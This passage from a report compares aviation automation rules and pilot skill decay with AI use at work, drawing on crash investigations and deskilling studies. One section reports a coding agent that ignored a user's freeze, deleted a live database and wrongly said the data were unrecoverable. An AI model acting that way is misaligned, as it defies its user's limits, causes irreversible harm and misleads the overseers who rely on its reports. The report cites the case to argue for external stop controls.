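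Colleagues considered both pilots proficient with the flight computer, and the captain had flown to Cali 13 times before. Aeronautica Civil's investigators thought he probably blamed his confusion on how he was using the computer and expected it to clear up if he kept trying, as it usually does. Stress may also have narrowed his attention. The agency's four probable causes included the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing and took too much work.

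Simpler navigation alone might not have saved the flight. If the crew had selected a heading back towards the centreline and kept descending, they could have hit the same mountain. Neither pilot remarked on the descent while they were lost. They needed to stop descending and climb to a safe altitude before working out where they were. A step-down rule that covers only the equipment would omit that step.

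### Air France 447, 2009

The Cali crew kept using automation they should have set aside, whereas the crew of Air France Flight 447 lost automation without choosing to. Their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure air pressure to give the airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a backup mode called alternate law.

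The aircraft was slightly nose-down and had begun to roll to the right. The pilot flying moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. Investigators quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation attributed these excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection. The aircraft climbed rapidly, and the stall warning sounded briefly twice. The crew did not connect the lost speed readings with the procedure for that situation, and they recognised too late that they had left their flight path. At the last recording, the nose was 16.2 degrees up and the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet per minute (AVweb, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*). It went from cruise to the sea in four and a half minutes (AeroSafety World, 2012), and all 228 people on board died.

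An instruction to disconnect the automation would have added little here. The pilots needed to hold the nose and engine power steady, which keeps a cruising airliner near its previous speed even if the speed display is wrong. The rule assumes that a crew can do that and then diagnose the fault. The investigators questioned this assumption, explaining that a crew who cannot first control the flight path also lose the chance to understand the situation and find the planned solution (quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training*, 2012).

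All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, according to the personnel records in BEA's full report. Practising the procedure did not ensure that they would recognise when to use it.

The handover was also incomplete. When the A330's guidance computers reject the data from at least two of its three air-data units, the flight director bars disappear, but the flight director stays on. The bars can then reappear while a pilot is flying by hand. ICAO advises crews flying by hand either to follow the bars or to clear them from the display. A person who takes over from a machine needs to know which parts of it are still providing guidance.

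Regulators recognised the general problem at about the same time. Werfelman (2012), in *Smoothing Automation's Path*, reported that the European Aviation Safety Agency had identified more than 100 issues in how crews interact with automation and had given 12 the highest priority. One was the difficulty of understanding the situation and regaining control when automation disconnects. The agency also listed alarms that signal a condition, such as a stall, but not the response, such as pushing the stick forward.

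### The no-blame go-around

Most pilots accept a stopping rule for landings. In a go-around, the crew abandon the landing, climb away and either try again or go elsewhere. Airlines commonly require one if the approach is not stable at a fixed height, typically 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. A stable aircraft is on the right path, close to its target speed and set up for landing, and both pilots can check these conditions on their instruments. Many airlines also have a no-blame policy, under which they will not punish a pilot for going around, even if the landing would probably have been safe.

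Pilots still go around much less often than the rule requires. Flight Safety Foundation research found that crews went around on only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. A promise not to blame the pilot doesn't remove the delay or the fuel cost, or change a crew's belief that they can still land. Aeronautica Civil named the crew's failure to discontinue the approach, despite numerous cues, as another probable cause of the Cali crash.

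A go-around also has risks. In a 2012 incident at Tel Aviv that SKYbrary lists, an Airbus A320 crew mismanaged the automation during the approach and again during the go-around. Pilots therefore have to practise go-arounds, and office staff who rarely finish a contract without AI would have to practise doing so.

### When people give up on a tool

Without a rule, people decide for themselves when a tool has stopped helping, and they may give it up too early or too late. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between forecasts from a statistical model and forecasts from a human. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

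METR's programming trial, which Rudis cites, shows the opposite error. Programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks with AI tools from early 2025 than without them, but afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of their time on output they threw away. Newer tools may well save time, but the trial matters for a step-down rule because the programmers could not tell from experience whether the tools were helping.

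Neither study tested a stopping rule. Together they suggest that "stop when the AI is no longer useful" would be a poor rule, because people would apply it too early after a visible mistake and too late during a long, unproductive exchange. A rule based on events a colleague could also observe would depend less on how the user feels about the tool.

### Triggers for AI assistants and agents

The invented contract team could add four triggers to its table of permissions:

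| Trigger | Lower setting | Who may stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompts have failed to correct the same fault | Drafting off for that clause, and the reviewer writes it | The reviewer |
| The output contradicts the contract or another source document | Flagging and drafting off for that contract, and the reviewer reads all of it | Anyone who sees the contradiction |
| The reviewer cannot explain the result in their own words | The reviewer deletes the suggestion and works from the contract, or asks a colleague | The reviewer, or a colleague who asks for the explanation |
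| The agent does something outside its task | The agent loses access to e-mail and the archive for all contracts | Anyone on the team |

The two-prompt limit comes from the two-challenge rule, and no experiment shows that two is the best number. The limit is meant to end the kind of persistence that investigators described at Cali, where each new attempt seemed likely to succeed. Asking again in a new chat should count as another attempt. ICAO similarly advises pilots not to try to solve an automation problem with habitual responses at the same level of automation.

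The third trigger may apply even when the output is correct. Suppose the assistant suggests a clause that limits the supplier's liability by reference to a statute the reviewer does not know. The clause may be good, but the reviewer cannot defend it if the other side objects. A reviewer can easily evade this trigger by asking the assistant for an explanation and repeating it, so a colleague should sometimes ask follow-up questions.

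After a trigger, the airline sequence still works with some changes. Suppose a reviewer at the same invented company asks the assistant to exclude indirect losses from a clause. The first draft omits the exclusion, and the second includes it but changes the agreed liability cap from £2 million to £1 million. The reviewer tells the team, turns drafting off for that contract, restores the last version a person approved and stops the agent from sending anything connected with the contract. Then she writes the clause herself. Later, before the team turns drafting on again, someone can investigate the assistant, perhaps by giving it old contracts whose risks the team already knows.

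Stopping is much easier than in an aircraft because a contract can wait. It is still useful to stop first, because a reviewer who begins by arguing with the assistant may go on changing a faulty draft. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause problems. For example, a contract may have gone to the other side but be missing from the archive, so the reviewer also needs a record of what the agent has done.

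A step-down rule comes too late for actions that cannot be undone. Airbus has one pilot confirm before the other moves a control such as an engine fuel switch to off. The contract team cannot undo sending a document, which is a reason to keep the agent's sending permission at "approve" however well it has performed.

The advice to use more automation under pressure also applies in an office. When there are too many contracts, the team can let the agent collect and file documents as usual, which frees time for reading. But if a reviewer is overloaded because the assistant's drafts need constant correction, a second assistant will probably add to the work. It may also repeat the first one's mistake if both read the same faulty scan, just as a second autopilot would have relied on the same speed data over the Atlantic.

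The no-blame promise has to cover stops that turn out to be unnecessary. The company should record stops to learn from them, but it should not ask reviewers to justify a stop before making it, and it should leave stops out of individual productivity figures. If managers rank reviewers by the number of contracts they finish, a written no-blame promise will probably have little effect.

### An agent that ignored a freeze

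A typed instruction to stop may not stop an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business network for software companies, described such a case in public posts in July 2025. He had spent more than a week building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit, and had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then wrote that he could not recover the data, but he restored them with Replit's rollback function.

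Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. He said it was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both measures restrict what the agent can do, whereas Lemkin's freeze depended on the agent following an instruction in a conversation. The agent's account of why it ignored the freeze is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible but incorrect explanation of its actions.

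On an Airbus, a pilot can disconnect the autopilot by pressing a button on the sidestick or by pushing the stick firmly, with a force of about 5 kilograms in pitch. The equivalent for the contract team is a control outside the chat that removes the agent's access to e-mail and files, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on it following an instruction. Everyone on the team should know where the control is, and someone should test it regularly while the agent is in the middle of a task.

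### Three conditions for a step-down rule

A step-down rule can work only if people can notice the failure, have a lower level of automation available, and include someone who can work at that level. At Cali, the crew knew something was wrong and could have navigated more simply with radio beacons and charts. They met the conditions on paper but still did not step down, so the conditions are not sufficient. Over the Atlantic, the disconnection was obvious and the lower level took effect immediately, but the pilots could not stabilise the aircraft with less automation.

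The contract team is weakest at noticing errors. When the assistant missed the liability limit in the invented supplier's contract, nothing on the screen looked wrong, and none of the four triggers would have applied. Pilots miss errors too, even with instruments to check against. The FAA cites an industry report in which pilots failed to notice 44 per cent of the sampled errors in entering data and using automated systems. Office workers often have nothing similar to check against, so the rule needs a check that can reveal missed errors. For some contracts, for example, the reviewer could list the risks before seeing the assistant's flags. A difference between the two lists would then be a trigger.

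Reviewers need enough time to work with less automation, as well as a setting that allows it. Turning off the flagging takes a second, but reading a long contract without it might take an afternoon. If the company has set its deadlines assuming that the assistant always works, a reviewer who steps down will be late. The team could reserve some time each week for this, or agree in advance which contracts can wait. SKYbrary reports that pilots who depend on automation avoid reducing it voluntarily, and that when full automation is no longer available, they tend to keep part of it instead of flying entirely by hand. A reviewer short of time might similarly turn off the flags but ask the assistant for a quick summary.

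The third condition depends on who is on duty. Suppose four of the twelve reviewers joined after the company introduced the assistant and have never reviewed a contract alone. The rule could require them to pass the work to one of the other eight when a trigger applies. That would be enough when one reviewer has a problem with one contract. But if the assistant failed for the whole team on a busy day, eight people would have to do the work of twelve without the tool the company had assumed they would have when it set deadlines.

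## How airlines keep pilots in practice at manual flying

A step-down rule needs someone who can do the work once the automation is off, but airline pilots get little chance to practise flying by hand because the autopilot flies most of each trip. Regulators therefore advise airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. This advice covers every part of manual flying, but airlines don't have to follow it. The law also sets a practice floor, which is the minimum amount of recent practice a rule requires before someone may do a job. For airline pilots, this floor counts only takeoffs and landings.

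### Advice to fly by hand on ordinary flights

The FAA uses a Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) to recommend action to airlines without requiring it. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002, 2013) reported that an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors, but it gave no figures. It said autopilots and autothrottles had made flying safer, but warned that using them continuously could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly. It recommended that airlines give pilots chances to hand-fly when workload is low and make clear when to use the automation, for example under high workload or on procedures that need an autopilot's precision.

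Four years later, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), or SAFO 17007, made this specific enough to put in an airline manual. It encouraged pilots to hand-fly the whole departure and arrival at least periodically, and sometimes the whole flight. Before doing so, a crew should consider the weather, terrain, time of day, traffic, their own fatigue and experience, the condition of the aircraft and the difficulty of the procedure. The captain then decides case by case.

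The 2017 alert also advised against blanket rules, such as never hand-flying at night or always hand-flying in clear daylight. It advised against quotas, such as at least ten hours of manual flight a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Chapter 3 of the 2022 circular on flightpath management repeats this advice and tightens the exception, accepting quotas only if they are "based on validated scientific evidence".

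The FAA does not explain its objection to quotas, but two reasons are easy to see. A pilot who is two hours short on the last day of the month has an incentive to hand-fly in unsuitable weather or traffic. A quota in hours also ignores what the pilot practices. Ten hours of holding an aircraft level would meet the quota but teach little about handling a late change of runway.

The circular makes airlines and pilots jointly responsible for keeping pilots in practice. It recommends that airlines plan how pilots will regain proficiency after both short and long absences. It also recommends regular time at the controls for the extra pilots on long flights, who relieve their colleagues and may rarely handle the aircraft.

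A weakness of this advice is that pilots practise in easy conditions, while the automation may fail in hard ones. The FAA therefore recommends simulator training, where crews can face unexpected problems safely. It warns that the usual hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not reveal a pilot's true skill, and suggests less rehearsed ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without flight directors, autothrust or help from controllers.

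Because the alerts are voluntary, the FAA could not assume that airlines had acted on them. It drew up a 20-minute survey for 324 respondents to ask what operators had done about the 2017 alert.

### Asiana Flight 214

Some airlines' policies discouraged manual flying. On 6 July 2013, six months after the first alert, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2014.

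The weather was clear, but the radio signal that guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high. The captain selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engine power back to idle. This combination stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed, and neither pilot realised it. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed, and the crew began a go-around too late.

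The NTSB found that Asiana's automation policy emphasised full use of all automation and did not encourage pilots to fly manually on ordinary flights. It concluded that more manual flying in the 777 during training would probably have helped the pilot notice the falling speed and add power. It recommended that Asiana change its policy so that pilots fly manually more often, both in training and on ordinary flights.

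The accident is stronger evidence against such a policy than a general worry about fading skill, because investigators could examine the policy, the training records and the flight data. But they also blamed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, the way Boeing and Asiana explained them, poor monitoring and fatigue. Hand-flying with all the automation off would not have taught the pilot when the autothrottle stops holding speed. He needed practice with the autopilot off and the autothrottle on, which is one of the combinations in the FAA's list.

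### Why pilots avoid practice

Permission alone may not persuade pilots to practise manual flying. IATA sent a questionnaire to more than 8,000 people in aviation, and 5,650 pilots answered. IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) describes airline policies ranging from requiring full automation except for takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible under certain conditions.

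The report found that managers at some airlines deal strictly with any deviation from the planned path. Pilots there avoid hand-flying so they won't be disciplined. This makes sense because a pilot who lets the autopilot fly will seldom have a small deviation to explain. An airline's disciplinary habits could therefore stop the practice that its policy encourages.

IATA recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to monitor pilots' manual flying without punishing them, and to correct any weaknesses found in the data. The survey relies on what pilots reported about their employers, so it cannot show how many airlines punish deviations or how much practice pilots miss for fear of punishment.

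Regulation also limits manual flying practice. Rules require pilots to use automation above a certain altitude, where aircraft fly close together vertically, and pilots told IATA that simulator sessions seldom cover high-altitude cruise. The crew of Air France Flight 447 lost their autopilot at 35,000 feet, where pilots cannot practise flying by hand with passengers on board.

### Two legal practice floors

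The advice leaves the amount of practice to judgment, but the law sets a minimum for some of it. *Pilot qualification*, a rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, forbids an airline to use a pilot who has not made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they will fly within the preceding 90 days. Takeoffs and landings in a good enough simulator count. The rule does not mention manual flight, although pilots usually fly takeoffs and landings by hand.

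People who run nuclear reactors have a floor of their own. Under the eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, a power-reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts in each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Both rules also say how someone who has fallen below the floor can come back:

| | Airline pilots (14 CFR 121.439) | Power-reactor operators (10 CFR 55.53) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |
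| Return after a lapse | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, including an engine failure on takeoff and a landing from a low-visibility approach | 40 hours of shift work under an operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers |
| Who certifies the return | The check pilot, who may demand more | An authorised representative of the plant |

Power reactor operators must work at least 56 or 60 hours a quarter, and those who fall short must work about two-thirds of that minimum under direction before resuming the job. The minimum is lower for simpler reactors that do not generate power, whose operators need four hours a quarter, or six hours under direction to return after a lapse.

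Both minimums measure activity but not how well the person did it. A reactor operator can meet the minimum in a quarter when nothing goes wrong. The shift rule covers more of the job than the landing rule, because an operator on shift has to keep up with the state of the whole plant. A pilot can satisfy the landing rule without navigating by hand or diagnosing a failed instrument during the 90 days. Many pilots meet it without flying a real aircraft, and Flying's *Comparing Currency* describes regaining landing currency in the simulator as routine.

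As of July 2026, the government's online text showed no change to the pilots' rule since June 2024. Nuclear regulation is changing faster. On 25 March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) affirmed new rules for commercial reactors, which Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, calls a voluntary alternative to the existing licensing route. Under the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, a plant that chooses the new rules designs its own programme for keeping operators in practice, including the steps for someone who has lapsed, and the NRC must approve it. The rule does not specify a number of shifts. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) also lists a revision of the older operator regulations, but their shift minimum was still in force in July.

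The new nuclear rule, like the FAA's position on quotas, leaves the amount of practice to the operator. But the NRC has to approve a plant's programme before the plant can rely on it, whereas an airline may ignore a safety alert.

### Which skills fade

A minimum practice requirement should cover the skills that fade fastest. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept the hand-eye skills they had learned well, but their memory for procedures, sense of where the aircraft was and ability to recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly.

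Casner and colleagues tested whether the same was true of pilots who fly regularly but with automation. Their 16 volunteers were active Boeing 747-400 pilots at US airlines, with an average of 17,844 flying hours. Each flew a full simulator at NASA with a second pilot who did what the volunteer asked but offered no advice. Two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

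The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. They flew assigned courses, speeds and altitudes with full automation, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, then by hand on basic instruments alone. They rarely strayed off course, but during a go-around they missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with the flight director and autothrottle on, and on only 2 of 32 with basic instruments. Casner and colleagues had already seen signs in the arrival phase that pilots might misunderstand the autothrottle when it works without the autopilot, the combination that confused the crew at San Francisco.

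The pilots' thinking skills were worse, and only one of the 16 made no errors when asked to fly an arrival, approach and go-around by radio beacons. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven pilots then misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards and three descended below the permitted altitude.

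The researchers also switched off the warnings that report instrument failures. When they made every airspeed reading wrong, all 16 pilots said something was odd, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose, and only five added power. Half the pilots set off the stall warning four times or more. Pilots who said they practised odd instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures each time.

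Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors between pilots. Following the flight computer attentively may preserve the skill, but better navigators may also find the task more absorbing. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

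*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), the other major study, found more loss of manual flying skill than Casner and colleagues did. The researchers had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, fly a precision approach by hand on basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights a month, flew less accurately, and the fleet predicted performance better than anything else. Haslbeck and Hoermann conclude that recent practice matters more than time since flight school or total flying experience. They suggest letting pilots fly on both kinds of fleet or switch between them more often.

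The two results are compatible. Casner and colleagues counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, such as being more than 10 knots off speed, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged how far pilots drifted from the ideal path. A decline in skill can increase the average drift without causing errors that big. Casner and colleagues also had no short-haul pilots to compare with. They describe the loss of hand-flying skill as rustiness, and say that Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues had seen much the same in a 2010 study of how manual handling related to recent flying experience.

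### What the simulator studies cannot show

Sixteen pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect. On the arrival, the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study missed the assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with full automation and on 11 of 48 when they flew by hand with the flight director. This nearly threefold difference was not statistically significant. Even if none of 16 randomly chosen pilots makes a particular error, up to 17 per cent of all such pilots might make it, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

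Haslbeck and Hoermann tested more pilots, but compared them in jobs they already held. Long-haul pilots also fly different aircraft and work different hours, so the gap may not come from practice alone. Neither study had tested the same pilots years earlier, so neither can measure decline directly. Pilots in a simulator know they are being tested and that nobody will be hurt, and a less accurate approach there doesn't show how often such a pilot would crash.

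Neither study varied the amount of practice. To justify ten hours a month, or three landings in 90 days, a researcher would have to give similar pilots different amounts of practice and find the amount below which they become unsafe. Without such a study, the FAA is right to be cautious about quotas. The legal minimum of three landings in 90 days may be sensible, but it lacks this evidence too, and it counts the skill that Casner and colleagues found most durable.

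### Rules an employer could copy

The easiest feature to copy is permission to work manually. In the invented company, the contract team's policy doesn't mention working without the assistant, so a reviewer who does it just looks slow. The team could add a sentence that lets any reviewer choose to review a contract unaided when circumstances permit. For contract review, the FAA's factors would become the time left before the deadline, how unusual the contract is, how tired the reviewer is and whether a colleague is free to help. A rule to review every short contract unaided would have the same faults as a blanket rule in the cockpit, since a short contract can be both urgent and unusual.

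Pilots who practise manual flying have protection that the reviewer in the invented team lacks. A colleague monitors the flight, and IATA advises the two pilots to agree beforehand when to switch the automation off and how to bring it back if the workload rises. The reviewer could run the assistant after finishing the review, to catch some of what the reviewer missed. If managers then counted those misses against the reviewer, they would recreate the fear that keeps pilots from hand-flying. The record of misses should guide training, as IATA wants flight data to do.

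The company could also require the eight reviewers who learned the job before the assistant arrived to review a minimum number of contracts without AI, such as two whole contracts each quarter. A reviewer who falls short would do the next two with a colleague, who would then sign off that the reviewer is ready. No experiment supports the number two, so it would be a starting point, and the company should change it if the supervised reviews go badly or show no problem at all.

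Which contracts count toward the floor matters more than how many it requires. Contract review is almost entirely thinking, and the pilot studies give more reason to worry about thinking skills than about hand control, although the skill of reading a liability clause may not fade the way navigating by radio beacon does. Editing clauses that the assistant has flagged should not count, because it resembles hand-flying with the flight director on, which Casner and colleagues thought probably does not keep pilots sharp at reading instruments. A contract should count only if the reviewer reads all of it and lists the risks before seeing any flags.

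The minimum practice requirement would not cover the four newer reviewers. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings hold only for pilots who had already mastered the skills, and airline pilots complete years of training and pass tests before the 90-day rule applies to them.

An airline breaks the law if it uses a pilot who has had less than the required practice. But the contract team's manager could waive the company's rule whenever the team was busy, so the company would need to name someone outside the team who can refuse a waiver.

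## Working without AI to keep or build skill

The contract team's minimum practice requirement for its eight senior reviewers draws on evidence about pilots. Researchers have since begun testing people who use AI, mostly doctors, programmers and students, for both deskilling (losing skills they had) and failed skill formation (never building them). Detecting deskilling requires measuring the same people before and after AI is introduced, while detecting failed skill formation requires comparing people who learned with AI to similar people who learned without it.

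### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera picture and marks possible polyps.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without this software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations before and 145 of 648 after, a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

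The study was not randomised, so the season, an existing trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical trade publisher, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The odds were still 31 per cent lower after the software arrived when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

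Reduced effort is another possible explanation. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the design of the Polish study cannot separate lost skill from a change in how hard doctors look. An employer would respond differently to each. Practice might restore lost skill, but a doctor who can still find polyps and has become less careful needs feedback on results more than extra practice.

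The Polish doctors also still did many examinations without the software, about 34 each in the three months after it arrived. If the fall was a loss of skill, this unaided work did not prevent it.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they had it, and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which didn't require laboratory results.

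| | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. The researchers had expected the gain to last after they removed the software, but once they adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were back where they had started. The experienced doctors barely changed. The confidence intervals for both groups rule out a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. Six doctors found fewer polyps after the trial than before it, five found more and two stayed level.

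The trial has its own weaknesses. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The less experienced doctors also gained experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of when the doctors were measured. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided examinations when Budzyń's team measured them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software. A loss might therefore be temporary. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, makes this explanation less convincing. They followed doctors for three years after the software's introduction, and detection in unaided examinations did not decline. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster than before. *Long-term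 learning and not deskilling*, a journal commentary on the study, calls it a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

On this evidence, experienced people may lose some unaided skill when they start using AI, but nobody has shown that they usually do. The risk is enough to justify a modest precaution, such as requiring a small minimum amount of practice without AI.

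### Learning a programming library

Programmers have to learn new libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 developers to learn Trio, a library that helps a program do several things at once. None had used it before. Each had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining the main concepts.

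The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the experiment. The widely quoted figure of 17 per cent is the gap between those two scores. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

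The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught them what the quiz asked. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
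|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

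The people in the top three rows scored about as well as those without AI. But they chose their own way of working, and a developer who wants to understand Trio will probably both ask more questions and score better. The top row also contains only two people. An employer could try these ways of working, but the table can't show that telling someone to ask questions would raise their score.

More than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or longer, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. The participants were new to Trio, took the quiz straight after the tasks, and had no job that depended on knowing the library.

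In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand to AI, but argues that they may learn more in total if they finish more tasks. If AI users learned 75 per cent as much from each task, they would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. This experiment can't settle the question because the AI users were barely faster. Goedecke attributes this to the half of them who retyped some or all of the assistant's code by hand. Retyping didn't improve their quiz scores either, which is another reason not to count tidying up AI output as practice.

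Goedecke also objects that GPT-4o was already an old model. A better one would probably have made the AI group faster. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the coding themselves to leave people knowing even less, since these agents require less of the user.

### Mathematics practice with two chatbots

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the design of an AI tool affects learning. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, then the students practised and took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, one group used textbooks and notes. A second had a chatbot that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. A third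 had a chatbot with instructions from teachers to give hints and withhold the answer.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Students with the hint-giving chatbot scored 127 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice and level with it in the exam. The hints avoided the harm but produced no extra learning measurable in the exam.

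The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. The researchers had supplied the hint-giving one with correct solutions, while the ordinary one gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time. Many students copied its answers, so some of the harm may have come from studying wrong ones. Testing a third chatbot that always gave away the right answer would have separated this harm from the harm of being given answers at all. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove some of the harm but also give students less reason to check the answers.

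Students with the ordinary chatbot wrongly believed they had learned as much as the textbook group, and those with the hint-giving chatbot wrongly believed they had learned more. An employer who asked trainees whether AI was teaching them the job could get a similarly mistaken answer. The trainees' finished work would be no better a guide, since both chatbot groups did much better than the textbook group while they could use the chatbot.

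The experiment covered one subject in one school, and the exam followed the practice within the same session.

### Experiments that disagree

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the learning experiments and finds that AI helped learning in some and hurt it in others. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and later tested everyone without it, under supervision. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked for explanations. People who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains without it.

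In other experiments, people who had used AI later did worse without it. Liu and colleagues ran trials with a total of 1,222 participants. AI improved immediate results but lowered later unaided results by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked it for solutions. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

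These results fit together if what matters is how much of the thinking the learner does. Fan considers this the best candidate explanation, but not an established one. In the reviewed experiments, researchers randomly assigned the tool or its settings, but never how much thinking people did with it. Similarly, employers can choose an assistant that gives hints, but a determined trainee can still keep asking for hints until there is nothing left to work out.

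Most of the participants were students. Wiles and colleagues came closer to a workplace by giving non-technical consultants AI for data-science tasks. Shen and Tamkin report that the consultants lost their new abilities when they no longer had the AI, and that Wiles's team compared the tool to an exoskeleton. Such a tool might suit a company that never planned to have those consultants do data science alone, but it would be a poor way to train someone who has to check the work.

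### Why one rule will not serve both groups

A minimum amount of practice without AI suits an experienced reviewer, who knows what a good review looks like and needs to do the whole job occasionally to stay familiar with it. If the reviewer misses something, a colleague can point it out in one sentence.

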